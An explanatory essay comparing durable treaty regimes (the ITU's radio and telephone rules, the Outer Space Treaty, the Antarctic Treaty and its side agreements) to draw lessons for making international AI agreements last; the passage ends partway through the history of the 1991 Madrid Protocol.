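# What long-lived treaty regimes show about making AI agreements last

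## What is a treaty regime, and what does it mean for one to last?

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. It may be called a "convention", "protocol", "charter" or "agreement", and the choice of title normally has no legal effect, according to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*. After signing an important treaty, states usually hold meetings, set up secretariats, conclude further treaties on narrower points, and settle into particular ways of reading the text. A treaty regime is the treaty together with these meetings, bodies, later agreements and practices.

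Several of the oldest regimes govern a technology, or a place that technology made accessible. The table lists the main ones, with the year states concluded the founding treaty or opened it for signature.

| Year | Treaty | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| 1865 | International Telegraph Convention, which founded the telegraph union that later became the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) | Telegrams that cross borders: procedures and charges |
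| 1906 | International Radiotelegraph Convention, with the first international radio rules | Wireless telegraphy, chiefly between ships and the shore |
| 1925 | Geneva Protocol | The use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war |
| 1959 | Antarctic Treaty | Antarctica: peaceful use, scientific research and territorial claims |
| 1967 | Outer Space Treaty | The exploration and use of space, the Moon and other celestial bodies |
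| 1968 | Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | The spread of nuclear weapons, civilian nuclear technology and disarmament |

States have since replaced the 1865 and 1906 texts, but the regime continued under the ITU's later treaties. The other four texts are still in force.

People who want international agreements on AI study this record because such an agreement would have to govern a technology that changes even while states negotiate. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement between the NATO states and China that caps the computing power used to train a model, and searches eight earlier arms control and environmental regimes for guidance on how such a cap might end. Finke compares AI to nuclear and biological weapons in the severity of the worst possible outcome, and to environmental regulation in the short-run economic cost of restraint. None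 of the eight regimes had criteria for ending the treaty entirely; their clauses mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the goal is reached. Other researchers borrow more widely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that they draw on the International Civil Aviation Organization and the physics laboratory CERN as well as on arms control. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, draws warnings from arms control, beginning with the US–Soviet talks of 1963 on a nuclear test ban. Some doubt that such comparisons help. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course, while *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) describes AI as "a fast-moving challenge with no consensus".

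### How a treaty comes into force

The Outer Space Treaty (text in United Nations, 2002) followed the usual sequence. It began as soft law, meaning guidelines and declarations that states adopt but that are not legally binding. In December 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a declaration of principles for activities in space. On 19 December 1966 the Assembly adopted the text of a treaty built on those principles, and the treaty opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 27 January 1967.

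Signing the treaty did not make a state a party, meaning a state with a legal duty to keep it. To become a party, a signatory also had to ratify the treaty, which means accepting its obligations, often after a vote in the state's legislature. A state ratified by depositing a document with the British, Soviet or US government. Under Article XIV, the treaty would enter into force once five governments had ratified it, including those three. Any one of the three, which included both leading space powers, could therefore have stopped the treaty from starting. It entered into force on 10 October 1967. A state that ratified later became a party on the day it deposited its document.

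### How parties change it

When a treaty has no rule of its own on some point, the default comes from the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The Convention took effect in 1980 and has 119 parties, according to the United Nations. Formally, it covers none of the six treaties in the table, because Article 4 limits it to treaties that states conclude after it has taken effect for them. This has limited practical effect because the Convention largely wrote down existing customary law, the practices that states have long followed and accept as binding.

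An amendment is a formal change to a treaty's text. The basic rule, in Article 39 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is that the parties may amend a treaty by agreement. Under Article 40, every party must be notified of a proposed amendment and may help negotiate it, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it. The others keep the old text. A state that joins later normally joins the amended treaty, but the old text governs its dealings with states that haven't accepted the amendment. The UN's guide gives a stricter default, which requires the consent of all the parties. Under Article XV of the Outer Space Treaty, an amendment takes effect when a majority of the parties have accepted it, and then only for those that have.

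Suppose the treaty had 100 parties, and one of them proposed extending its ban on nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit to weapons of every kind. Once 51 parties accepted, the new ban would bind those 51. The other 49 could go on putting conventional weapons in orbit, and the old text would still apply between the two groups. If the 49 included the states with the most rockets, the amendment would mainly bind states with little ability to put weapons in orbit. Under Article 41, two or more parties can also change the treaty just among themselves, so long as the treaty does not forbid it and the change neither harms the other parties' rights nor undercuts the treaty's purpose.

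Drafters can avoid these defaults. They can put technical details in an annex, a list or schedule that the parties may change by a quicker procedure than the main text. *Change and the Law of Treaties* (Binder, 2024) gives the conventions on pollution from ships and on trade in endangered species as examples. Drafters can also provide for tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough states object, and soften it with an opt-out, which lets a state refuse a change that binds the others. Or they can begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets aims and institutions and leaves the specific duties to protocols, which are further treaties with their own parties.

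Parties can also change what a treaty requires without amending its text. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to take account of the parties' later agreements about the treaty's meaning, and of later practice that shows such agreement. Binder starts from the tendency of treaties to "freeze" the law when they are adopted, and regards interpretation as general treaty law's most important means of accommodating change. International judges have allowed the meaning of generic terms such as "commerce" to evolve. "Weapons of mass destruction" in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty looks like such a term, since it could cover a weapon that nobody had built at the time.

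However, interpretation can adapt a treaty only within fairly narrow limits. The wording constrains it, and later practice counts only if it shows that all the parties agree. A court can't simply rewrite the treaty either. Binder's example is a 1977 treaty between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube, which led to a dispute. In 1997 the International Court of Justice found both Hungary and Slovakia in breach and told them to negotiate a solution in line with the treaty's purpose. They still had not found one when Binder wrote, more than 25 years later, even though the treaty had only two parties.

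### How a treaty ends

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a party may leave a treaty, or the parties may end it, either as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent. Article XVI of the Outer Space Treaty lets any party withdraw by giving a year's written notice, with no reason required. Some treaties have a sunset clause instead of a withdrawal clause, or in addition to one, which ends the treaty on a set date unless the parties renew it.

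A few treaties have neither, and Finke gives the UN Charter as an example. Under Article 56, the default is that no party may leave such a treaty unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and a party that leaves must give at least twelve months' notice. Omitting an exit clause therefore has a legal effect, though a legal bar does not physically stop a state from leaving.

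A state that wants to leave a treaty because technology has changed could invoke Article 62, on fundamental change of circumstances, but the conditions are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach, or use the rule to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary. Finke suggests that members of an AI agreement might meet the test if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than theirs. That argument may be weaker than it seems, because Finke also recommends a withdrawal clause for this event, and parties that had written one could hardly claim they had not foreseen it.

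### Three kinds of success

Whether a treaty is in force is a legal question, and people often confuse it with whether the regime has adapted or achieved its purpose. Here, a treaty is durable if it stays in force and its main parties remain in it. A regime adapts when what it requires or covers is changed to fit new facts. It achieves its purpose when the parties get the result they made the treaty for. A regime can do any one of these while failing at another.

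The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, whose parties renounced war as an instrument of national policy, has lasted without achieving its purpose. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's entry *Treaty providing for the Renunciation of War* lists the pact as in force and notes that a provision of the UN Charter has effectively replaced it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Mailbag*, the legal scholar Matt Waxman observes that the pact has no enforcement mechanism, that states using force almost always claim some justification, such as self-defence, and that they may have had nothing to gain from leaving the pact. A treaty's age therefore doesn't show that it works, because states have no reason to leave a treaty they can ignore without consequence.

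The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had unlimited duration, but it ended in 2019 after achieving its main goal. By the deadline of June 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to NATO, eliminating a whole category of weapon from their arsenals. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty. It then suspended the treaty in February 2019 and withdrew that August, according to the US Department of Defense. How much the ending detracts from the achievement depends on whether one thinks the purpose was to destroy those missiles or to keep such missiles from ever returning.

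Rules can also outlive the treaty that contained them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with commentary, cites the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947. A new agreement replaced it in 1994 but kept its rules and placed them under a new institution, the World Trade Organization. Counting only treaties in force would wrongly classify the 1947 agreement as a failure.

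The climate regime has adapted but has not, so far, achieved its purpose. Its framework convention dates from 1992, the parties meet every year, and they have added the Kyoto Protocol and then the Paris Agreement. Binder calls climate treaties highly sophisticated examples of accommodating change, but also describes a rapidly worsening climate. Some of the adaptation reduced what parties must do. Support for Kyoto's binding targets faded, and the duties in the Paris Agreement are broader, vaguer and mainly procedural. Many parties miss even the procedural duties. Finke reports that new national climate plans were due by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 parties had submitted them by September.

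Purpose is the hardest of the three to judge. Dates of entry into force and withdrawal are public, and a researcher can compare what a regime required in 1970 with what it requires now. But nobody can observe whether the United States or the Soviet Union would have stationed nuclear weapons in orbit without the Outer Space Treaty.

### The pacing problem

Many people think attempts to adapt rules to new technology are bound to fail. The law professor Gary Marchant, in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018), uses the term "pacing problem" for technology's tendency to move faster than the rules meant to govern it. This problem should be severe for treaties, because many governments have to agree before anything changes.

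Kulesza (2026), in *When law finally arrives, technology already moved on*, gives recent examples of law lagging behind technology. Courts did not confirm that cryptocurrency counts as property until 2019 in England and 2022 in Singapore, and by then fraudsters had reorganised their schemes to defeat enforcement. States adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, but in April 2026 it still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force. Its procedures for cross-border legal help take weeks, while thieves move the money in minutes. Kulesza adds that some of the worst offenders operate from states that are themselves implicated. Faster drafting would not persuade a government that shelters the fraud to act against it.

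The examples support the claim that law lags behind technology in some fields, though they mix that lag with other problems. They cannot show that law always lags, and a single treaty that covered an invention its drafters had never heard of would refute that claim. The claim that law usually lags is harder to test, because failures are easy to collect, while rules that continue to cover new devices get little attention.

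It is also unclear how to fix the lag where it exists. One popular remedy is technology-neutral drafting, which avoids naming particular devices. The legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses argued in 2007 that such techniques might deal properly with existing technologies but fail as technology changes, and that what matters is the wider set of institutions that keeps the law fair and effective. She was writing about legislation, but if her argument carries over to treaties, regimes whose members meet regularly to revise the rules should have done better than regimes that rely on careful wording. The ITU's radio rules, which date from 1906, are the longest test of that prediction.

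## How has the ITU kept its radio rules current while its telephone rules stalled?

The ITU administers two binding sets of rules. The Radio Regulations divide up the radio spectrum, the range of frequencies that phones, satellites, radars and broadcasters use. The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) set general principles for telephone and other telecommunication services between countries. The two have the same legal rank because the ITU's Constitution lists both as "Administrative Regulations". The same governments negotiate them, with one vote each, and the same article of the Constitution governs how a state becomes bound by a revision of either. Yet states have revised the Radio Regulations nine times since 1995, most recently in 2023, while they have revised the ITRs once since 1988, and dozens of governments refused to sign that revision.

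The radio and telephone rules are one of the closest comparisons in treaty history, since they share the same organisation, members and formal procedure. But they are only two cases, and they differ in several ways at once.

### One revision cycle, step by step

The radio rules began with a commercial quarrel. The Marconi company, which dominated early wireless, told its operators not to exchange messages with ships that carried rivals' equipment. In Berlin in 1906, governments agreed that coast stations and ships must accept each other's messages whatever system they used, and set aside two wavelengths, 300 and 600 metres, for public traffic between ship and shore. Today's regulations allocate frequencies from 8.3 kilohertz to 275 gigahertz among about 40 "services", the ITU's term for kinds of use such as broadcasting, mobile communications and radio astronomy.

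The core of the regulations is a table. Each row is a band of frequencies, and three columns show which services may use it in each region: Europe, Africa, the Middle East and northern Asia; the Americas; and the rest of Asia and the Pacific. Changing a row takes about four years. ITU's founding texts, the Constitution and the Convention, set the basic procedure (*Collection of the basic texts of the International Telecommunication Union*, 2023).

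Each World Radiocommunication Conference recommends an agenda for the next conference and a preliminary agenda for the one after that. The 2023 conference recommended topics for 2027 and, provisionally, for 2031. The ITU Council, a governing body of 48 member states, then settles the final agenda with the agreement of a majority of the ITU's members. A government therefore cannot normally arrive with a surprise proposal for a frequency band that others use.

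Over the next three years, engineers do most of the work. Six study groups, open to governments and companies, calculate whether a new use could share a band with existing ones. They work out, for example, how far a phone mast must stand from a satellite dish. A preparatory meeting collects the results in a report that lists possible ways to handle each agenda item, usually including making no change. Meanwhile, governments agree on joint positions in six regional groups, so the conference does not have to start from 194 national positions.

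The conference lasts about four weeks. Its rules allow votes, but delegates almost always decide by consensus, meaning that no state formally objects. They put the agreed changes into "Final Acts", which 151 states signed in 2023, and choose a date for them to take effect. Most of the 2023 changes took effect on 1 January 2025. Signatories apply the changes provisionally from the date they take effect, and a signatory that sends no decision within 36 months counts as bound, which is a form of tacit acceptance.

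Consensus among so many governments would be much harder without the footnotes. A state that wants a different arrangement from its region's can ask the conference for a footnote with its name in it. In 2023, delegates identified the band from 6,425 to 7,125 megahertz for mobile phone networks in Europe, Africa and the Middle East. The United States had already opened the same frequencies to Wi-Fi and kept them there, while Brazil and Mexico used a footnote to identify the band for mobile networks. Every conference also has a standing agenda item that lets states delete their names from footnotes they no longer need. Article 4 of the regulations also lets a state depart from the table, provided that its stations cause no harmful interference to those that follow the rules and claim no protection from them.

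In the last step, the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau checks the frequencies that states assign to their stations against the regulations and records them in the Master International Frequency Register. A recorded assignment has a right to international recognition, and other states must take it into account when they plan their own. The Radio Regulations Board, which has twelve elected members, handles disputes and interprets the rules. Its decisions affect billions of dollars of commercial and military infrastructure, according to *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026). So a government that wants protection for its satellites has a strong practical reason to stay in the system and follow its rules.

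### From proposal to rule: satellite constellations

A state that plans a satellite system files it with the ITU and then has seven years to start using the frequencies. Filing early is an advantage, because later systems must coordinate with earlier ones. These rules were workable when a system meant one or a few large satellites. From about 2014, companies began to plan constellations of hundreds or thousands of small satellites in low orbits, and the regulations had no separate test for when a constellation counted as in use. One working satellite could secure the frequencies for all of them, so a company could in principle launch one and make its rivals coordinate with a thousand that might never exist.

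The Radiocommunication Bureau raised the problem at the 2015 conference, and delegates asked for studies. The next conference, held in 2019 at Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt, adopted Resolution 35, which applies to constellations in the main commercial satellite bands. After the original seven years, an operator must have 10% of its satellites in orbit within two more years, 50% within five and all of them within seven. If it misses a milestone, its recorded system is reduced to at most ten times the number of satellites in orbit at the first milestone, twice the number at the second, and the actual number at the last. For example, an operator that filed for 10,000 satellites needs 1,000 in orbit by the end of year 9. If it has only 600, its recorded system is cut to at most 6,000.

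The conference adopted this rule in the same year that SpaceX launched its first sixty Starlink internet satellites. Companies had been filing for about five years by then, but most of the satellites had not yet been launched, so the rule is a counterexample to the claim that treaties always arrive too late. Delegates returned to it in 2023 to consider what should happen when a constellation shrinks after meeting its milestones. The rule only limits the hoarding of frequencies, and leaves collisions and debris to space law outside the ITU.

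### What happened to the telephone rules

For most of the union's history, governments revised the rules for telegrams and telephone calls quite readily, holding nine telegraph conferences between 1868 and 1908. In most countries a state monopoly ran the wires, and the monopolies needed a way to settle accounts. If someone in Kenya called someone in France, the caller paid the Kenyan operator, which owed the French operator a share of the accounting rate, a price per minute the two had agreed in advance.

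In Melbourne in December 1988, states merged the telegraph and telephone rules into the ITRs, which took effect in July 1990. The new text kept the accounting rates, but Article 9 allowed "special arrangements" outside them. During the 1990s governments privatised their operators and opened their markets to competition, and in 1997 a group of 69 made binding commitments on telecommunications through the World Trade Organization. Operators increasingly bought and sold capacity under private contracts, and internet traffic largely bypassed the accounting rates from the start. In a statement annexed to ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), a participant listed as Hill argues that the clause on special arrangements is what enables internet traffic, in which case the most useful provision in the ITRs may be the one that let operators work outside most of the others.

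The ITRs had no scheduled revision. Only a World Conference on International Telecommunications can revise them, and one takes place when the Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's four-yearly assembly of all members, decides to hold it. In 2006 the Plenipotentiary Conference called one for 2012, and delegates met in Dubai from 3 to 14 December of that year.

By then the argument was about the internet. Alexander describes two camps: the United States and its allies wanted companies, technical bodies, civil society and governments to keep running the internet together, while Russia and China favoured government control. In Dubai a group that included Russia and China circulated a proposal to write state control over internet governance into the treaty, but withdrew it after it leaked. The remaining text was much milder. Article 6 committed states to try to keep networks secure, and Article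 7 asked them to take measures against spam. An opening article excluded the content of communications from the whole treaty. A separate, non-binding resolution invited states to discuss internet matters in the ITU.

Opponents feared that governments would use the articles on security and spam to justify inspecting and blocking messages, and that the resolution would give the ITU a foothold in running the internet. But the consensus broke instead over a sentence in the preamble that recognised a right of member states to access international telecommunication services. Iran called for a vote, and the sentence passed by 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions. The US delegation then announced that it would not sign. Of the 144 states entitled to sign, 89 signed in Dubai, including Russia, China and Brazil. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and the members of the European Union did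 not.

The new text took effect on 1 January 2015 for the states that had accepted it. The rest stayed with the 1988 text, which also still applies between the two groups, as the Vienna Convention provides by default for amendments. The ITRs have lasted, since no major party has left, and in a sense they have adapted, but the changes bind mainly the states that wanted them.

### Three expert groups and the Doha conference

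Since Dubai the ITU has set up three expert groups on the ITRs, none with the power to amend the treaty. Each was open to all member states and to the companies and other organisations that take part in the ITU's work. The first group met four times in 2017 and 2018, the second six times between 2019 and 2022, and the third six times between October 2023 and January 2026.

The third group had to consider new trends in telecommunications, evidence on whether operators still use the ITRs, and whether "high-level guiding principles" remain relevant. According to the ITU's account, members disagreed on all three. They also disagreed on whether having two versions of the treaty matters. Some thought the Vienna Convention settles which text applies, while others thought the split hampers the treaty and damages the ITU's image.

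European governments surveyed their operators and found none that used the ITRs, and none for which the two versions had caused a problem. The Regional Commonwealth in the field of Communications (RCC), a group of former Soviet states, ran its own survey and found that operators there do apply the ITRs, some through direct references in commercial contracts. Both surveys came from governments with a position to defend, so neither is neutral, but their findings are compatible. The ITRs could well be in everyday use in one region and unused in another, which would explain why some states want to update them and others see no reason to.

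The contributions also suggest fading interest. Hill submitted six of the seven papers at the fourth meeting, in February 2025, and European states jointly submitted the other. Hill's proposals for a new text would have extended the ITRs far beyond telephony, with limits on cyber weapons, disclosure of AI training data, and a ban on giving AI systems full control of critical telecommunications infrastructure. None of these proposals became a common position of the group.

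The final report to the 2026 Council says the ITU could suspend the discussions, suspend them until there is consensus on how to proceed, convene another expert group to look for that consensus, or call a new world conference to revise, streamline or abolish the ITRs. The group could not agree on any of these options. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) lists only the last three. The RCC wants the new conference. It argues that parties with no interest in the treaty should not stop others from improving it, and that those who prefer the 1988 text could keep it. This is legally sound, but it would repeat the outcome of Dubai, with some parties under a new text and others under the old one.

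The decision fell to the Plenipotentiary Conference, held in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that two days before the conference opened, a group of African countries proposed changes to Resolution 146, which governs how the ITU reviews the ITRs. Other proposals sought to end the reviews. The Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, opposed new treaty negotiations and cited the divisions in Dubai.

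The ITU has not made public how Doha settled the matter. According to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, but the closing announcement gives no details on the ITRs, and only authorised users can read the provisional text. The priorities listed in Gibson's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026) do not include the ITRs either. A decision to hold a new treaty conference would probably have been news, so it seems most likely that Doha postponed the matter in some form, though that is a guess.

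Gibson reports that governments in Doha agreed to promote secure and interoperable uses of AI, support international standards, and help developing countries build skills. They also agreed to support lunar exploration with new approaches to radio spectrum and orbits. Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) calls this the union's first resolution on the subject. These decisions direct the ITU's work and place no limits on anyone's AI. Binding rules on lunar frequencies would have to come from the next radio conference, which has the subject on its agenda and is scheduled for the end of 2027 (ITU, 2026).

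### Why did the radio rules do better?

The fixed revision cycle is the most obvious possible reason, and it fits Bennett Moses's argument that institutions matter more than wording. It makes compromise easier, because a government that loses on a frequency band in 2023 can try again in 2027, and it gives engineers a deadline. The telephone rules (the ITRs) went 24 years between revisions, and in 2012 delegates were trying to settle the grievances that had built up over the internet age in two weeks.

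But the radio regime is much older than its regular conference cycle. A reform of the ITU in 1992 introduced the cycle with an interval of two years, which states later lengthened to three or four. Before that, radio conferences were irregular. None revised the rules between 1912 and 1927, when broadcasting began, and only specialised conferences met between the general overhauls of 1959 and 1979. The regime survived these gaps, so the cycle cannot explain why it has lasted, although it probably explains some of the speed with which the rules have changed since 1992. States may also have scheduled regular conferences because they already wanted frequent changes. The sixteen expert meetings on the ITRs suggest that meeting regularly achieves little when the participants have no power to decide and no shared wish to change anything.

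A second explanation is that radio signals cross borders, so if two neighbouring countries use the same frequency in the same place, both may lose service. Once a common frequency table exists, each government gains by following it as long as most others do, and the country's phone makers and satellite operators gain a larger market. Telephone prices have no such effect on outsiders, since an unusual contract between operators in Kenya and France does not disrupt calls in Japan.

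The history of the telephone rules supports this explanation. States revised them repeatedly while monopolies had to settle accounts with one another, and the effort faded when operators found that they could do without the rules. The organisation, the voting rules and the kind of treaty stayed much the same, but the need disappeared. Need does not guarantee good behaviour, though. In 2024 the Radio Regulations Board called on Russia to stop interference from its territory with European satellites, and the Board has no power to punish anyone. The need for frequencies does seem to keep states in the union. Alexander notes that states have kept Russia out of elected ITU posts since its invasion of Ukraine, yet Russia remains a member, and the United States and China both won seats on the Board in Doha.

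Only some AI agreements would work like the radio table. A state that ignored common technical standards that let AI systems from different countries work together would mostly hurt itself. But a state that secretly broke a limit on how powerful a model anyone may train could come out ahead.

The Radio Regulations have lasted partly because governments could settle political disputes over radio by allocating orbital positions and bandwidth. In 1976 a group of countries on the equator claimed sovereignty over the parts of the geostationary orbit above them, the ring in which a satellite stays over one point on the ground. Delegates rejected that claim. In the 1980s developing countries demanded guaranteed positions in the orbit before rich countries took them all, and delegates responded with a plan that reserves a position and frequencies for every member. Some attribute the difference between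 the radio and telephone rules to scope, because the Radio Regulations deal with technical matters rather than values. That is partly right, since the Dubai text fell apart over security, spam and access, which all touch on how governments treat their citizens or each other. But radio also raised bitter political disputes, and the governments in Dubai had nothing comparable to orbital positions and bandwidth to divide.

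The quarrel over the internet explains why so many states refused the 2012 text, but privatisation and private contracts had made the 1988 text marginal before the quarrel began. The quarrel also doesn't fit the years since very well. Alexander, who as a US official managed the handover of the internet's address system to a non-governmental body, thinks the open battles over internet governance are fading. If the quarrel were the main obstacle, the ITRs should have become easier to revise. Instead, the third expert group ended in deadlock, as one would expect if half its members had no use for the treaty at all. Still, CircleID's reports show that the ITU's role in the internet was in dispute on the eve of Doha, so the quarrel may be fading less than Alexander thinks.

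Governments in the ITU have kept the Radio Regulations, which are a treaty, up to date as broadcasting, satellites and mobile phones arrived. This counts against the much broader claim by some members of the expert group that there is a "fundamental incompatibility" between an inflexible treaty and fast-moving technology. The claim could still hold for competitive markets in which companies can contract with each other without a treaty.

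The lunar item at the 2027 conference should help show how much the fixed conference cycle keeps the radio rules current, apart from states' need to prevent interference. Few states will have equipment on the Moon by then, so interference there will be an immediate problem for only a handful of governments. If delegates still adopt binding rules on time, the fixed cycle deserves more credit than the earlier history suggests.

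## How did the Antarctic Treaty take on new subjects without amending its text?

The parties to the Antarctic Treaty have never amended its text, whereas the ITU revises its radio rules every few years. Twelve states signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. It has no rules on mining, fishing or tourism, because hardly anyone was doing these things in Antarctica at the time. Between 1972 and 1991, states negotiated four separate agreements to sit beside the treaty, including ones that ban mining and regulate fishing. In the past decade new rules have often stalled, because the parties decide by consensus and one or two governments can block a decision.

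### The bargain of 1959

The twelve were the countries whose scientists had worked in and around Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme, according to Arctic Portal's *The Antarctic Treaty*. Seven of them (Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway) claimed parts of the continent. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 Argentine sailors fired over the heads of a British party landing at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of these claims and reserved the right to make their own.

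Article I of *The Antarctic Treaty* reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests but lets governments use soldiers and military equipment for research, which matters because armed forces supply many of the stations. Article II continues the freedom of research that scientists had in 1957–58, and Article III commits the parties to exchange plans, staff and results. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.

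Under Article VII, every state with a vote at the treaty's meetings may send observers to inspect any station at any time, without asking permission. The Soviet Union accepted this while resisting on-site inspection of its own territory in arms control talks. States still use this right. In January 2026, the United States inspected sites including Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations.

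The seven claimants would not have accepted any of this without Article IV, which sets the territorial question aside. A claimant gives up none of its claim by joining, the United States and the Soviet Union keep their grounds for making one, and a state that rejects all claims may go on rejecting them. While the treaty is in force, nothing a state does in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. China, for example, has built stations in the sector that Australia claims. The stations give China no title to the land, and Australia doesn't weaken its claim by leaving them alone. Chile can likewise admit a Russian inspector to a Chilean station without conceding that the land isn't Chilean. The parties have left the question of ownership open for 65 years.

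### How a state earns a vote

The treaty has 58 parties, but only the 29 consultative parties make decisions, according to the Ministry of the Environment of Japan's *Overview and key outcomes of the 48th Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting (ATCM48)* (2026). The twelve original signatories hold this status permanently. Any other party has to earn it under Article IX by doing substantial research in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. The remaining parties may attend the meetings but can't block decisions. Binding decisions, called "measures", take effect once every consultative party has approved them, according to the British Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (2022).

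This arrangement kept the deciding group small at first and gave ambitious outsiders a way to join it. In 1983 Malaysia began a campaign at the United Nations against what it saw as a rich countries' club running a continent that belonged to everyone. India and Brazil became consultative parties that same year, and China followed in 1985, so some of the developing countries best placed to lead the opposition gained a stake in the regime. The drawback is that consensus now needs 29 governments instead of twelve.

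In principle, a country qualifies for a vote through its scientific work, but the existing consultative parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can refuse an applicant for other reasons. Ukraine has blocked Belarus, and China and Russia have blocked Canada, according to Daily Maverick (2026). The 2025 meeting in Milan and the 2026 meeting in Hiroshima both ended without agreement on either country, and the Hiroshima meeting also failed to agree on Türkiye.

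An AI agreement could copy the two classes of member, but the test for gaining a vote would not transfer well. States can earn a vote under the Antarctic Treaty by doing research in Antarctica, which the drafters wanted to encourage. If states earned votes by training the most powerful AI models, the agreement would reward the activity it might be meant to limit.

### Adding subjects one treaty at a time

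Until 1991 an amendment to the treaty needed the agreement of every consultative party, and it still does unless one of them calls a review conference. A separate agreement is just as hard to reach politically when the same states negotiate it, but it can cover its own area, have its own members and institutions, and leave the terms agreed in 1959 alone. The consultative parties have negotiated four such agreements.

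| Signed or adopted | Agreement | Entered into force | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Convention for the Conservation of Antarctic Seals | 1978 | Limits on seal hunting |
| 1980 | Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources | 1982 | Fishing and the marine ecosystem |
| 1988 | Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities | Never | Licences for mining and oil drilling |
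| 1991 | Protocol on Environmental Protection (Madrid Protocol) | 1998 | Environmental protection and a mining ban |

The parties regulated sealing through a separate convention, not a measure under the treaty, because many Antarctic seals live on floating ice and Article VI of the treaty leaves states' rights on the high seas untouched. They negotiated the convention after a Norwegian ship made a trial hunt in 1964, and it set yearly catch limits, such as 175,000 crabeater seals. Commercial sealing never returned on any scale, so nobody has tested the limits.

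By the late 1970s fishing fleets had moved on to krill, the small shrimp-like animals that whales, seals and penguins eat. States agreed the marine convention in response, according to *The governance of Antarctic krill* (2026). The convention requires its members to manage the whole ecosystem rather than one species at a time. It also reaches farther north than the Antarctic Treaty, to roughly where cold Antarctic water meets warmer water. A commission of 26 states and the European Union, known as CCAMLR, meets in Hobart each year to set the rules. A state can join without being a party to the Antarctic Treaty, but the convention still binds it to the treaty's ban on military activity and to Article IV, the settlement on territory.

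### How a mining ban replaced a mining licence

Mining was harder to regulate, because issuing a mining licence implies that somebody has the right to grant it. Oil prices rose steeply in 1973, and around the same time a research ship drilling in the Ross Sea found traces of gas. The consultative parties asked their citizens not to mine while they worked out rules, and in 1982 they opened formal negotiations under the New Zealand diplomat Chris Beeby. They adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities* in Wellington on 2 June 1988.

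The convention would have kept Antarctica closed to mining unless every member of a new commission agreed to open an area. Without that agreement, a company could still have prospected once the state sponsoring it had given notice. In an opened area, a committee of ten states, including the United States, the Soviet Union and any state that claimed the area, would have set the conditions and issued permits, first for exploration and later for extraction.

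France was the first government to express doubts about the convention, according to The Strategist's *Antarctic environmental anniversary a reminder that diplomacy is key to regional security*. In Australia, environmental groups were already pressing Bob Hawke's Labor government when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground and spilled oil in Alaska in March 1989. The opposition leader, John Howard, then came out against the convention, which left Hawke defending the less popular position. In May 1989 Australia announced that it would not sign.

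Blay and Tsamenyi (1990), in *Australia and the Convention for the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, considered both economic and environmental motives for Australia's decision against the convention. Australia claims about 42% of the continent, and the convention did not guarantee claimants the royalties that a landowner would expect. The treasurer, Paul Keating, had also opposed the convention within the government, as the press reported shortly before the decision. It is hard to say how much each motive mattered, since they all favored the same decision.

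All seven claimants had to join the convention before it could enter into force, as Malthus reported in June 1989 in *Ice convention ‘closes a gap’*, so one refusal was enough to kill it. Peter Wilkniss, the head of the US polar research programme, told Malthus that the opposition was "very unexpected". Britain was already preparing a law to carry out the convention. The convention's defenders had a serious argument. The voluntary pause on mining was meant to last only until rules came into force, so if the convention failed and nothing replaced it, Antarctica might end up with no mining rules at all.

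In August 1989 Hawke and the French prime minister, Michel Rocard, proposed a ban on mining and a new convention to make Antarctica "a nature reserve and a land of science" (Hawke 1990, *Statement by the Prime Minister*). Hawke presented this as a change within the treaty system rather than a challenge to it, and named Belgium, Italy, West Germany and India as early supporters. The parties took up the proposal at their regular meeting that year and held special meetings on it in 1990 and 1991. New Zealand, which had steered the negotiations on the earlier minerals convention, stopped pursuing its ratification. The United States, the last important holdout, accepted the draft in July 1991 after negotiators added a clause letting a state withdraw if it later failed to get the ban lifted.

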